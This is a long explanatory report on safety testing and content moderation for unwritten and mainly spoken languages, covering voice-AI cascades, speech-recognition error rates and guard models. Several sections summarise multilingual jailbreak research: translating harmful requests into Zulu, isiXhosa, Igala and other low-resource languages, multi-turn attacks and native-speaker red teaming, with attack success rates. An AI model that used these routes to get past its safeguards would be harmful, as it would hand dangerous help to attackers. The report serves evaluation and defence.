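# Safety Evaluation and Content Moderation for Unwritten and Primarily Oral Languages

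## Which languages are unwritten or mainly spoken, and how do their speakers use AI?

Safety evaluation means testing an AI system for harmful behaviour, for example by asking it how to make a poison to see whether it answers. Content moderation means finding, judging and acting on posts, recordings or broadcasts that break a platform's rules. Both developed around written text, much of it in English. Testers type their questions, and filters scan for words. These methods are poorly suited to a large share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, which people rarely or never write. An unwritten language has no writing system in regular use. A primarily oral language has a written form, but most of its speakers use it mainly or only in speech. Speakers of these languages increasingly use AI systems and social media by voice, but researchers know much less about how safe those systems are for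 them than for people who type in English.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The words "unwritten", "oral" and "low-resource" mean different things, though they are often used interchangeably. A safety test that works for a low-resource language may be impossible to run for an unwritten one.

Around a thousand people near Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania speak Hadza, which has no writing system in regular use. Linguists have devised an alphabet for it, but as of the mid-2010s speakers had not adopted it. A tester therefore cannot give speakers written prompts in Hadza and has no agreed transcript to check a recording against.

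Hokkien, a Chinese language of Fujian, Taiwan and Southeast Asia, has too many spellings. *Speech-to-Speech Translation For A Real-world Unwritten Language* (2022) calls it unwritten in its title but mentions a few possible writing systems, none of them widely adopted, so two people can write the same sentence differently and both be right. Unsettled spelling is common. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that inconsistent spelling was among the most frequent faults in transcripts commissioned in hundreds of languages for a speech recogniser at Meta.

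Wolof has an official Latin-script spelling in Senegal, but schools there teach mainly in French, so many people who speak Wolof all day do not read it. One of the 26 projects in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* is collecting open speech and text in Wolof and Pulaar so that people who never went to school can use AI. Many of them could not read a safety warning in Wolof, even if it were perfectly written. Keren and colleagues had the same problem when gathering data. Some native speakers were uncomfortable with the written form of their language, so typists transcribed for them or someone digitised handwritten notes afterwards, and each additional person involved made accuracy harder to maintain.

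isiXhosa is a written language in every ordinary sense. South African schools teach it, and it has newspapers and novels. What it lacks is digital material in the quantities that AI training consumes, which makes it a low-resource language: one with little text or labelled speech available for training AI models. The label describes data, not writing. Most unwritten languages are low-resource too, but plenty of low-resource languages have a long literature.

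### How many languages are unwritten?

The best-known estimate of the number of unwritten languages comes from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. Its *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* states that the 28th edition lists 7,159 living languages, of which 4,153 have a developed writing system. The other 3,000 or so, about 42 per cent, are "likely unwritten". Omniglot, an online encyclopedia of writing systems, reports only 917 languages that are not written at all, a count it takes from the database ScriptSource. Keren and colleagues add that ScriptSource has insufficient information about the scripts of another 2,586. Much of the gap between 917 and 3,000 therefore probably consists of poorly documented languages, which ScriptSource leaves unclassified and Ethnologue lists as likely unwritten.

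The number of unwritten languages also depends on the definition. Ethnologue generally lists a script for a language only if someone has published works in it. It excludes alphabets that appear only in dictionaries and grammars about the language, and spellings used mainly for texting or social media. A language that people text in every day could therefore count as unwritten, even though moderators would have plenty of text to read. A language can also count as written when hardly anyone uses its alphabet, and Ethnologue acknowledges that it does not always have information about use. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), by Google's keyboard developers, offers a guess that perhaps half of all language communities had not yet developed even an informal online spelling.

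The total number of languages is also uncertain, because no sharp line separates a language from a dialect. The 29th edition of Ethnologue lists 7,170 living languages, while the linguist Damián Blasi, writing in the magazine SAPIENS, prefers a range of 7,000 to 8,000. About 150 signed languages have codes in the international standard that Ethnologue follows, and Ethnologue records no writing system for any of them. Its 3,000 unwritten languages therefore presumably include signed languages, for which voice technology is no help.

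These figures are counts of languages, not speakers. Fewer than 1,000 people speak each of 1,431 languages as a first language, and if many of those languages are unwritten, the 42 per cent of languages that are unwritten may be spoken by a far smaller share of people. Most people affected by the safety problem are probably like the Wolof speakers above, whose language has an alphabet that they do not use. No catalogue gives a total for them.

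### Calls, voice notes and video

*Kakugo* (2026), a paper on small language models for low-resource languages, points out that most languages are primarily spoken, so a spoken interface may suit their speakers better than a keyboard. ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, argues for providing one through ordinary phone calls, because many farmers have limited literacy and small keypads, and even those with smartphones often keep mobile data switched off. The mobile operator MTN runs such a service, Miss Baza. MTN's chief executive, Ralph Mupita, explained in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) that a caller with a basic phone asks a question aloud in one of four languages and hears a spoken answer drawn from the internet.

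Voice AI services often do not work in the languages their callers grew up speaking. In Zambia, the social enterprise Viamo added an AI feature, Ask Viamo Anything, to a free information line and opened it to all the line's users in November 2024. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) reports that the feature worked only in English, the first language of about two per cent of Zambians. For other countries, Viamo said in a 2024 press release that it would give priority to the languages its speech recogniser supported best, beginning with Urdu, Hindi, English and Swahili. Viamo's *Voice AI at population scale* now advertises conversation in the caller's own language but does not list the languages. The choice of language is a safety matter because of what people ask about. News and health made up more than half of the content that callers heard on the Zambian line between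 2015 and 2024, and Deshpande suggests that some callers treat the line as a substitute for radio or television. Users of the AI feature said that they felt comfortable asking it about more sensitive subjects.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, which farmers reach by phone line, WhatsApp or an app. English, Swahili and Hindi were relatively straightforward to support, but Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar were harder. Even where a speech recogniser or translation model existed for these two languages, the components often performed too poorly together to support a service. A survey of more than 800 users found high satisfaction, but 30 per cent of respondents had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, so the survey reveals little about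 farmers who cannot read.

India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched the translation platform Adi Vaani in September 2025, starting with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. Many of the languages it supports have traditionally been passed on orally, according to the Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025), although Santali also has its own alphabet. The Free Press Journal's *Govt launches beta version of Adi Vaani* lists health communication and news of government schemes among the platform's purposes, and mistranslations in these areas could do real damage. By November 2026, according to IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026), the platform offered text translation in nine languages, along with speech translation, and had about 6,500 monthly users. That is still a small number compared with the some 104 million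 people India's 2011 census counted in its Scheduled Tribes. The platform's speech data are also limited. State institutes had contributed around 300 hours in total, against a goal of 100 hours for each language.

In West Africa, UNICEF's *AI in Play* (2026) describes work with three startups on tools in Bambara, Twi and Mooré, tested in schools and clinics. In Morocco, according to GSMA's *ToumAI* page, the startup ToumAI received a grant in January 2026 to build a voice interface in Maghrebi Arabic and Berber. It would work offline and let rural people who read little use digital and financial services.

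People also use social media by speaking and listening. They can send a voice note, which is a short recording shared through a messaging app, without having to spell anything. Live audio rooms and short videos let one person address thousands without writing, and radio programmes reach more people when listeners share clips of them. Pictures may matter as much as sound. Collis and colleagues report that typing or recording a question put off many first-time rural users, and that one of the farm services therefore moved to an app built around images and video. Moderators must judge speech on these channels without any accompanying text, often with tools that barely cover the language.

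### The basic terms, by way of one phone call

Collis and colleagues describe a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who rings an advice line and asks in Swahili when she should plant. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes her question, and a translation model puts the text into English. The system then fetches a weather forecast, and a language model, a program that generates text, combines it with planting advice from stored farming documents. A translation model turns the answer back into Swahili, and a speech synthesiser reads it to the farmer five to eight seconds after she spoke. A voice system that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and reads the answer aloud is called a cascade. Mistakes at each stage carry into the next. In one farm service, a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" reached the search step as "mosquitoes".

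Engineers measure a recogniser's accuracy by its word error rate (WER). They count the substituted words (S), the missing words (D, for deletions) and the added words (I, for insertions) in a transcript, and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller says ten words, and the transcript gets two wrong, omits one and adds one, the word error rate (WER) is 40 per cent. UNICEF reports that its project cut the WER for Bambara from 42 to 22 per cent by April 2026, or from about four errors in every ten words to about two. That is a large gain, but two errors in ten words can still obscure the point of a question. WER gives every word the same weight, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the". It also requires a correct transcript for comparison. With Hokkien, a scorer may count a legitimate spelling as an error, and Hadza has no customary written form.

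A speech-native model takes in audio without a separate transcript. In principle this suits unwritten languages, and the Hokkien researchers built their translator similarly, so that it did not depend on intermediate text. But a speech-native model still has to learn the language from recordings, and for many languages few exist.

A caller may ask for something dangerous. Developers use safety training to teach language models to decline harmful requests, and the refusal rate is the share of such requests that a model declines. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. It may be an elaborate fiction or simply the same request in another language. Some testers also use code-switching, mixing two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, as many multilingual people do in everyday speech.

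A harmless answer does not prove that the safety training worked. The model may have misunderstood a request for poison as a question about pesticide, and such accidental safety could disappear as soon as the model learns the language better. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, a set of jailbreak tests for African languages, therefore sort answers into three groups: jailbroken, refused and deflected, with the "deflected" label reserved for replies that miss the point of the request. (Papers on jailbreaks, theirs included, often use the abbreviation ASR for "attack success rate", which has nothing to do with speech recognition.)

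Many services check the main model with a guard model, a classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models also have to work in the user's language. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model that *SpeechJBB* (2026) cites, covers 17 languages. Developers and researchers look for weaknesses in all these protections by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output. For *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), three native speakers of each language tested reworked machine-translated prompts and changed their approach based on the model's replies.

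### Which languages researchers have tested

Most of the evidence on refusal outside the major languages comes from typed prompts. *TukaBench* covers English and seven African languages. The red-teaming study with native speakers used Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and *LSR* (2026) tested four West African languages, including Yoruba. All of these languages have a written form. The results carry over to unwritten languages to the extent that scarce training data causes the failures, because unwritten languages have even less of it. But a model trained on almost no data in a language might comply with more harmful requests, or it might understand so little that most of its answers are harmless by accident. Typed tests in isiZulu cannot show which would happen, and they bypass the speech recogniser.

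Tests with spoken requests have the reverse limitation. They show how models cope with sound, accent and mixed speech, but not how they behave in a language that has no text to learn from. *RedVox* (2026) reviewed 38 speech models and found that only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that named the languages tested. The testing was mostly in English, and no model was tested in more than eight languages. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examined whether audio models can recognise unsafe content in spoken dialogues, used only synthetic voices and cautions that its findings may not hold in other languages or cultures. *SpeechJBB* includes code-switched speech, which is closer to how many people talk. In India, the research centre AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform in August 2026 that assesses voice AI and safety across Indian languages, accents and dialects, according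 to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published safety test that uses spoken requests in an unwritten language. Part of the reason is that speech recognisers need transcripts to learn from. Keren and colleagues therefore limited Omnilingual ASR to languages with at least one established writing system. It recognises more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser supported, and can learn a new one from a handful of examples, but each example must pair a recording with its text.

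## Where can safety checks fail between a spoken request and its answer?

Suppose a Khasi speaker in the Indian state of Meghalaya phones a voice assistant and asks how to poison a neighbour's cattle without anyone finding out. The assistant is a cascade of components that first identify the caller's language, transcribe the question and translate the transcript into English. A guard model checks the English text, and a language model writes an answer. A second translation step and a speech synthesiser then turn the answer into spoken Khasi. Researchers have tested most of these components on real recordings or posts.

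The guard model and the language model both work from the translated transcript, not the recording. If transcription drops the word for "poison", neither model has anything harmful to detect. Khasi is useful for tracing such errors. It has a written form, so researchers can compare a transcript with a correct version, but OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, Whisper, does not support it.

### Identifying the language

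Software that chooses from a fixed list of languages assigns every recording to one of them, even if the right language is not on the list. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, ran 28 open speech recognisers on 50 low-resource written languages. One Khasi recording was a Bible passage about Jacob and Leah. Whisper's largest version transcribed it as a Malay sentence meaning "We thank you for watching". In the imaginary call, the same mistake would turn a question about poison into a polite farewell. The guard model would let it through, and the language model would probably reply politely. The caller would get no harmful answer, but only because the question was transcribed wrongly.

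Speech recognisers can confuse unrelated languages, such as Malay and Khasi. Keren and colleagues report that closely related languages in the training data can also mislead a recogniser, as can languages with more than one script, such as Urdu. Their Omnilingual ASR models therefore accept an optional code for the language and script. Supplying the code improved accuracy mostly on recordings that the model would otherwise have transcribed in the wrong language or script.

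A phone service could ask callers to choose their language from a menu, but naming a language helps less if the recogniser was not trained on it. Zolkepli gave the name of each language to the smaller version of Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser from China. Its character error rate (CER), which uses the WER formula but counts characters instead of words, fell only from 60.9 to 51.5 per cent. Naming the language can also increase errors when people code-switch. On a Malay test, Whisper's CER rose from 8.9 to 14.9 per cent when Zolkepli specified Malay, because the recogniser then translated the English words mixed into the speech.

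Some language labels in the training data are also wrong. Keren and colleagues asked proficient speakers to check samples of newly commissioned data in 206 languages and found incorrect language codes in 20 of them. In a cascade, a wrong label can affect later steps if the system uses it to choose a translation model or the language of the reply.

### Invented words in the transcript

The Malay sentence is a hallucination, meaning fluent text with no basis in the recording. It probably comes from video subtitles, because OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the web.

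In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in a language with millions of speakers. They tested 37 recognisers on an hour-long studio recording of one man reading from Mali's constitution. OpenAI had not trained Whisper on Bambara, and all five versions tested had word error rates between 107 and 123 per cent. Substituted and missing words cannot outnumber the words spoken, so a rate above 100 per cent means the recogniser also added words that were not spoken. Two versions wrote a Bambara sentence in Arabic script, and another transcribed the same sentence as a long string of sixes.

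Plausible inventions are harder for a developer to notice than a string of sixes. For *HALAS* (2026), a collection of difficult recordings, human annotators marked hallucinations in the transcripts produced by several modern recognisers. Depending on the recogniser, 21.4 to 43.8 per cent of the recordings produced a hallucination. Some occurred in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25 per cent, so a transcript can be almost entirely correct and still contain an invented phrase. Developers could filter out the thirty phrases that accounted for about three-quarters of the hallucinations, but the rest would remain.

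Other tests have found far lower rates. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), four existing recognisers hallucinated on no more than 0.053 per cent of Mandarin recordings. The rate was at least four times as high for dialect speech and at least six times as high for code-switched speech, but stayed below 0.4 per cent. The rates in *HALAS* are much higher because its audio was harder and probably because it defined hallucination differently. The Bambara results are the closest evidence for languages that a recogniser does not support, but they count errors of every kind, not just hallucinations.

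Invented text can cause a safety check to miss a harmful request by replacing it with something innocent, as in the Khasi example, or to flag a harmless call about the weather by adding a threatening phrase.

### Error rates in newly covered languages

Commercial speech recognisers still cover few languages. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, released for public preview in December 2026, supports 65. Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600, and its largest model has a character error rate below 10 per cent in 78 per cent of them, according to Meta's software page for the system, *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library* on PyPI. Updated models released in December 2025 are more accurate, and some can transcribe recordings of any length, whereas the standard models accept only clips shorter than 40 seconds.

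The 78 per cent figure is less reassuring for a phone service because much of the test material is people reading religious texts aloud, while a phone call is much closer to spontaneous speech. In one of Keren and colleagues' comparisons, the same model got 2.9 per cent of characters wrong on such readings and 20.3 per cent wrong on spontaneous speech that the project had collected. The two sets cover different languages, so the type of speech may not explain the whole gap. Zolkepli also found that languages recorded from many speakers in short clips were harder to recognise than those recorded from a few speakers in long ones.

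The table gives average error rates for Omnilingual ASR models. The tests used different recordings and model sizes, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source | Languages and conditions | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Keren and colleagues | 249 languages with more than 50 hours of training data | 3.1% |
| Keren and colleagues | 546 languages with less than 10 hours | 18.0% |
| Keren and colleagues | Languages newly added through the project's own data collection | 22.6% |
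| Keren and colleagues | 32 languages left out of training, with ten transcribed examples supplied | 14.4% |
| Zolkepli | 50 low-resource languages, no extra training | 27.8–31.5% |
| Zolkepli | The same 50 languages, after training on about 98 minutes of speech per language | 9.5% |
| Diallo and colleagues | Bambara, formal text read in a studio | 15.1% |

The 32 languages left out of training have a lower error rate than the newly added ones, but half of the 32 are well-resourced languages, such as German, with cleaner test recordings. Without the ten examples, models got 26 to 31 per cent of their characters wrong.

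Averages also hide large differences between languages. Keren and colleagues had fewer than ten hours of training speech each for Puno Quechua and for Eloyi, a Nigerian language. The largest model's CER was 1.3 per cent for Puno Quechua and 38.9 per cent for Eloyi.

Omnilingual ASR still does much better than general-purpose recognisers. In Zolkepli's test, most of the models that list up to a hundred languages had character error rates (CERs) between 50 and 85 per cent before extra training. Errors remain common in later work with the Omnilingual recordings. Two small recognisers in *MoLGE* (2026), which covers 495 languages, had average CERs of about 24 and 25 per cent.

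A recogniser with a low CER can also get many words wrong. The Omnilingual model with a CER of 15.1 per cent on Bambara had a WER of 62.6 per cent. The lowest WER in that test, 46.8 per cent, came from a much smaller recogniser that the Malian group RobotsMali had built for Bambara. UNICEF's figure of 22 per cent for Bambara comes from a different project and is not directly comparable. Even after extra training, the best model in the Zolkepli study had a WER of 35.2 per cent, and Zolkepli describes output of this quality as a draft to correct.

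All these results are for written languages. The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1600 languages* cites Meta's estimate that users could in theory extend the system to more than 5,400 languages. But they would need transcribed examples, which an unwritten language such as Hadza lacks.

### The same words in different spellings

People can still understand some wrongly transcribed text. When Keren and colleagues left German out of a model's training, the question "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") came out as "vas comt als nekstes". A German speaker can read this easily, but a filter searching for particular words would find only one of the four. Misplaced spaces also cause problems. Bambara often joins words into long compounds, and in Diallo and colleagues' test a recogniser split *kiritigefanga* ("judicial power") in two. Mostly because of such splits,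 one phrase had a word error rate of 85.7 per cent but a character error rate of only 5.9 per cent.

Language models handle variation better than word lists do, but their judgements are still unstable. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label about 4,500 Urdu social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The posts were in Nastaliq, the usual form of the Urdu script, or in Latin letters, with or without English mixed in. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. The most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its label for 15.9 per cent of posts, and the least consistent, Qwen-2.5-7B, for 31.6 per cent.

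The models labelled between 2.4 and 9.9 per cent of all posts harmful in English but normal in Urdu. Because that total includes harmless posts, the models missed a larger share of the posts they had flagged in English. The English label can also be wrong, so not every disagreement is missed hate speech.

The paper attributes the changes to script, but translation changes the language as well. Labels changed least for posts in Latin letters, which is better evidence about script. However, those posts came from separate datasets, one of which had labels for emotions instead of harm, so the content may explain part of the difference. The study didn't test the models on the same Urdu post in both scripts. If script matters, whether a speech recogniser outputs Nastaliq or Latin letters could determine whether a guard model flags a caller's words.

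Urdu has 246 million speakers and plenty of text online. Improvised spellings of a rarely written language would be much scarcer in training data, and classifiers would probably judge them less consistently, although this study did not test such spellings.

### Translation into English

Translation can soften a request or reverse it. "How do I get the cattle to eat this?" and "How do I stop the cattle from eating this?" may differ by a single verb or particle in the original language. Translating a word as "treat" instead of "poison" would make a request sound like a veterinary question. Kara-Isitt and colleagues instructed their models not to soften or sanitise the posts, but did not count how often the models did so anyway.

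The choice of translation system can change how a post is labelled. One test used both Google Translate and a small version of Meta's open translation model NLLB-200 to translate the same 125 Urdu posts. Depending on the model doing the labelling, between 14 and 23 per cent of posts received different labels for the two translations. A service could therefore change which posts it flags just by switching translation suppliers.

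A translation model with its own safety training may also refuse to translate. This happened 29 times in the study, 23 of them with GPT-4o. If a cascade passes the refusal along as though it were the translation, the guard model checks only the refusal and classifies it as safe. Developers could instead treat such refusals as a warning sign.

Some systems translate speech directly into English text. Keren and colleagues adapted their recogniser to do this and scored it with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. The largest model averaged 37.1 on a test of 21 languages and 20.8 on a different test of 101, so quality appears to fall as coverage widens. Direct translation avoids the problem of spelling the original language, but errors are harder to trace because there is no transcript of the original speech to inspect.

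### From the guard model to the spoken reply

Even a perfect translation contains only the caller's words. "You have a lovely house" can be a compliment or a threat, depending on how someone says it. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that a cascade discards accent, emotion and speaking style before the language model receives the request. A guard model that reads the transcript lacks the same information. *AudioGuard* (2026) combines a text classifier with one that analyzes the sound to try to recover this information.

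If the guard model misses a harmful request, the language model may still refuse it. But both models read the same translated transcript, so a single error can defeat both checks. For example, if a harmful request appears in the transcript as "thank you for watching", neither model receives the original request.

A second translation then turns the English reply into the caller's language. A guard model that checks only the English version cannot detect a mistake introduced afterwards, such as a lost "not" in "do not give this to children".

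Speech synthesis can also add errors. *OmniVoice* (2026), which presents a multilingual synthesiser, reports character error rates (CERs) for synthetic and human speech in 102 languages. The synthetic speech had a higher CER than human recordings in Burmese (12.2 against 6.8 per cent) and Cantonese (21.9 against 11.0), but a lower one in Fulah (7.7 against 12.3). The Fulah result may only mean that the transcription software transcribed a clear, regular voice more accurately. Only Fulah listeners could confirm that the speech is easy to understand.

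### A worked example

The following percentages are assumptions chosen to show how errors add up. They are not measurements of any real system. Suppose that 1,000 callers make harmful requests in an unsupported language:

- The system identifies the language correctly 95 per cent of the time, leaving 950 requests.
- The transcript keeps the harmful meaning in 70 per cent of those, leaving 665.
- The translation keeps it in 85 per cent of those, leaving about 565.
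- The guard model flags 90 per cent of those, or about 509.

In a single line:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51

The system catches about 51 per cent of harmful requests, even though three of its four components work at least 85 per cent of the time. Most of the losses occur before the guard model runs. A perfect guard model would raise the share caught only to about 57 per cent, whereas improving transcription from 70 to 90 per cent would raise it to about 65 per cent.

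This calculation is correct if each percentage describes only the requests that the previous steps handled correctly. But developers often test each component separately. Multiplying those separate scores assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a request with a bad transcript is no more likely than any other to be mistranslated or misclassified by the guard model.

If the errors are not independent, the same four scores are compatible with any result from 40 to 70 per cent. The system catches 40 per cent if no request fails at more than one step, because the failures then add up to 5 + 30 + 15 + 10 = 60 per cent. It catches 70 per cent if all the failures at the other three steps fall on the 30 per cent of requests that fail at transcription.

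In practice, errors at different steps probably overlap, because a noisy line or an unfamiliar dialect can disrupt several steps at once. Overlap raises the share of harmful requests caught overall but concentrates the failures on particular people. In the extreme case, if 30 per cent of callers spoke a dialect that the system could not handle at any step, it might catch 70 per cent of harmful requests overall while missing every one from those callers.

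Not every request that the checks miss leads to a harmful answer, because the language model may refuse it or misunderstand it and say something harmless. The example also assumes that the checks miss a request whenever one step fails, although a guard model might still recognise a dangerous word in a garbled sentence. The 70 per cent figure for transcription is the hardest to replace with a measurement, because neither WER nor CER measures how often a transcript keeps the harmful part of a request.

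### The same call in a speech-native model

Aloufi and colleagues divide audio models into three types by where they interpret speech. In a cascade, a text-only language model interprets a transcript of the speech. An audio-text multimodal model takes in sound and text together, though text usually remains central to how it follows instructions and writes answers. An audio-native model works on representations of the sound itself and uses little intermediate text. The last two types are speech-native.

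The taxonomy also distinguishes two ways of feeding sound into the model. One uses continuous strings of numbers, which preserve more of the speaker's accent and emotion. The other converts speech into a limited set of discrete units, like the word fragments language models use for text, and loses some fine detail.

In a speech-native assistant, the Khasi caller's question goes straight to the model, so no recogniser can replace it with a Malay sentence, its spelling does not matter, and no separate translation step can soften it. The caller's tone of voice may also reach the model, but preserving the voice has a drawback. When Aloufi and colleagues used synthetic voices to put the same English requests to two multimodal models, the safety of the answers varied with the speaker's accent.

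A model that takes in sound directly may still not understand Khasi. Google's Gemma 4 12B processes the sound wave without a separate audio component. When Zolkepli asked it to transcribe the 50 low-resource languages, it got 72.9 per cent of characters wrong. It wrote Finnish as Arabic or Spanish, and Gujarati in the script used for Hindi. Two smaller Gemma models with a separate audio component got 39.8 and 43.5 per cent wrong. A model that mistakes Finnish for Arabic is unlikely to have understood the request, although a transcription test does not measure understanding directly.

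Speech models can also hallucinate content that the speaker never said. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) examined two speech-native models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. They rarely invented content when transcribing VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, but did so in up to 20 per cent of cases on noisier telephone conversations. All the recordings were in well-resourced languages. The same kind of error could be harder to notice in a voice assistant, because the model might answer a question the caller never asked and leave no transcript to show it.

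Developers who save the transcript and translation from a cascade can check each step with a Khasi speaker, which they cannot do with a speech-native model. Aloufi and colleagues argue that a cascade makes it difficult to tell whether a problem began with the recogniser or the language model, which is true if testers have only the final answer.

Removing the transcript also removes the guard model's input. A developer could run a recogniser alongside the speech-native model to supply the guard with text, but this would bring back the cascade's errors. A detector that works on sound would avoid them if it had been trained to recognise harmful requests in spoken Khasi. The developer could also leave the request unchecked and examine only the answer. If the model replies directly in spoken Khasi, a text-based guard would need a Khasi recogniser for that too.

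## Do models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little written data?

If the Khasi caller's question about poisoning cattle gets past the guard model with its meaning intact, the language model can still refuse to answer. In a cascade that translates everything into English, the refusal depends on the model's English safety training. But many chatbots process the caller's language directly, and developers have used mostly English examples to train them to refuse. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether that training carries over to languages with less text online. Their tests use typed requests in languages that have a written form, so the results apply to unwritten languages only by inference.

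### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and sorted them by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, compared with 79 per cent with low-resource languages.

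The 79 per cent is the success rate for an attacker who tries four languages in turn and needs only one of them to work. The rates for single languages were 53 per cent in Zulu, 43 in Scots Gaelic, 29 in Hmong and 16 in Guarani, so no group of speakers faced a 79 per cent failure rate. When combined in the same way, the rate was 22 per cent for four mid-resource languages and 11 per cent for four high-resource languages, so the gap between languages is still real.

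*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each of which makes up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In these three, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 14.9 per cent of the prompts and GPT-4 to 10.2 per cent, about three times the rates in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. In English, both models' rates were below 1 per cent.

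The rates rose steeply when Deng and colleagues added a well-known English jailbreak text to each prompt. Averaged over the nine languages, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 80.9 per cent of prompts and GPT-4 to 40.7 per cent. The English rates also rose, to 72.1 and 28.3 per cent, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak rather than the language.

### Later tests that disagree

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Dylan Marx and Marcel Dunaiski of Stellenbosch University found that translating harmful prompts was rarely enough to get harmful answers from seven newer commercial models. They machine-translated the MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and kept the 47 that translated best. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10 per cent of the prompts in any language. Its highest rate was 17.4 per cent, or about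 eight prompts, in isiZulu. Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

The paper interprets this as great progress since 2023 because it says Deng and colleagues found a harmful-answer rate of 83.49 per cent in Kiswahili. That figure does not fit their results for plain translations. ChatGPT's harmful-answer rate averaged 14.9 per cent across three languages and was 28.3 per cent in Bengali, so it can have been no higher than about 16.5 per cent in Kiswahili. The larger figure probably comes from their test with added jailbreak text. Answers to single requests in Kiswahili may have become safer since 2023, but by much less than the comparison implies.

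Marx and Dunaiski also replayed 55 conversations in which the harmful aim emerges gradually over several messages. In English, between 52.7 and 83.6 per cent of them ended in a harmful answer, depending on the model. The range was 60.0 to 78.2 per cent in Afrikaans and 41.8 to 70.9 per cent in Kiswahili, and no model exceeded 58.2 per cent in isiXhosa or isiZulu. On average, switching from English to another of these languages did not help an attacker, although Claude 3.5 Haiku gave harmful answers more often in Afrikaans (60.0 per cent) than in English (52.7 per cent). The choice of conversations somewhat favours attacks in English, because they came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded in that language.

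Because a replayed script cannot respond to what the model writes, native speakers corrected the opening message of each conversation and then continued it themselves with three of the models, for up to ten messages. Three people tested each language, except Kiswahili, which had one tester.

| Language | Replayed translations | Live testers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
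| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

The paper concludes that poor machine translation, rather than stronger safeguards, kept the isiXhosa and isiZulu rates down. Replies in those languages were more often irrelevant or garbled, which supports this. The gains from live testing are weaker evidence. Testers in English gained 15 points with nothing to translate, so adapting to the model's replies could explain all of a 12-point gain. Results also depended heavily on individual skill, with the three isiZulu testers ranging from 29 to 79 per cent. The paper's conclusion also reports gains of about 30 points for isiXhosa and isiZulu, which do not match its results table.

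By contrast, *LSR*, a benchmark by Godwin Faruna, shows lower refusal rates in four languages with less written data than English. In January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of the benchmark's harmful requests in English, but only about 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 in Igbo, 40 in Hausa and 35 in Igala. Igala, which has some two million speakers and very little text online, is the closest of the four to an unwritten language.

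### Why the results differ

The table sets the four tests side by side, leaving out the added jailbreak text and the longer conversations.

| Test | Models | Requests per language | Scoring | English | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 520 | People, from English translations | 1% harmful | 16–53% harmful |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 315 | GPT-4, from English translations | 1% harmful | 10–15% harmful on average |
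| Marx and Dunaiski | Seven commercial models | 47 | People, from English translations | Lowest rate for every model | At most 17% harmful |
| *LSR* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | Search for English refusal phrases | About 10% not refused | 45–65% not refused |

Marx and Dunaiski may have found fewer failures than Yong and colleagues because they tested newer models, whose developers had had time to respond to the 2023 papers. Model age cannot explain the results of *LSR*, which tested a newer Google model than Marx and Dunaiski did.

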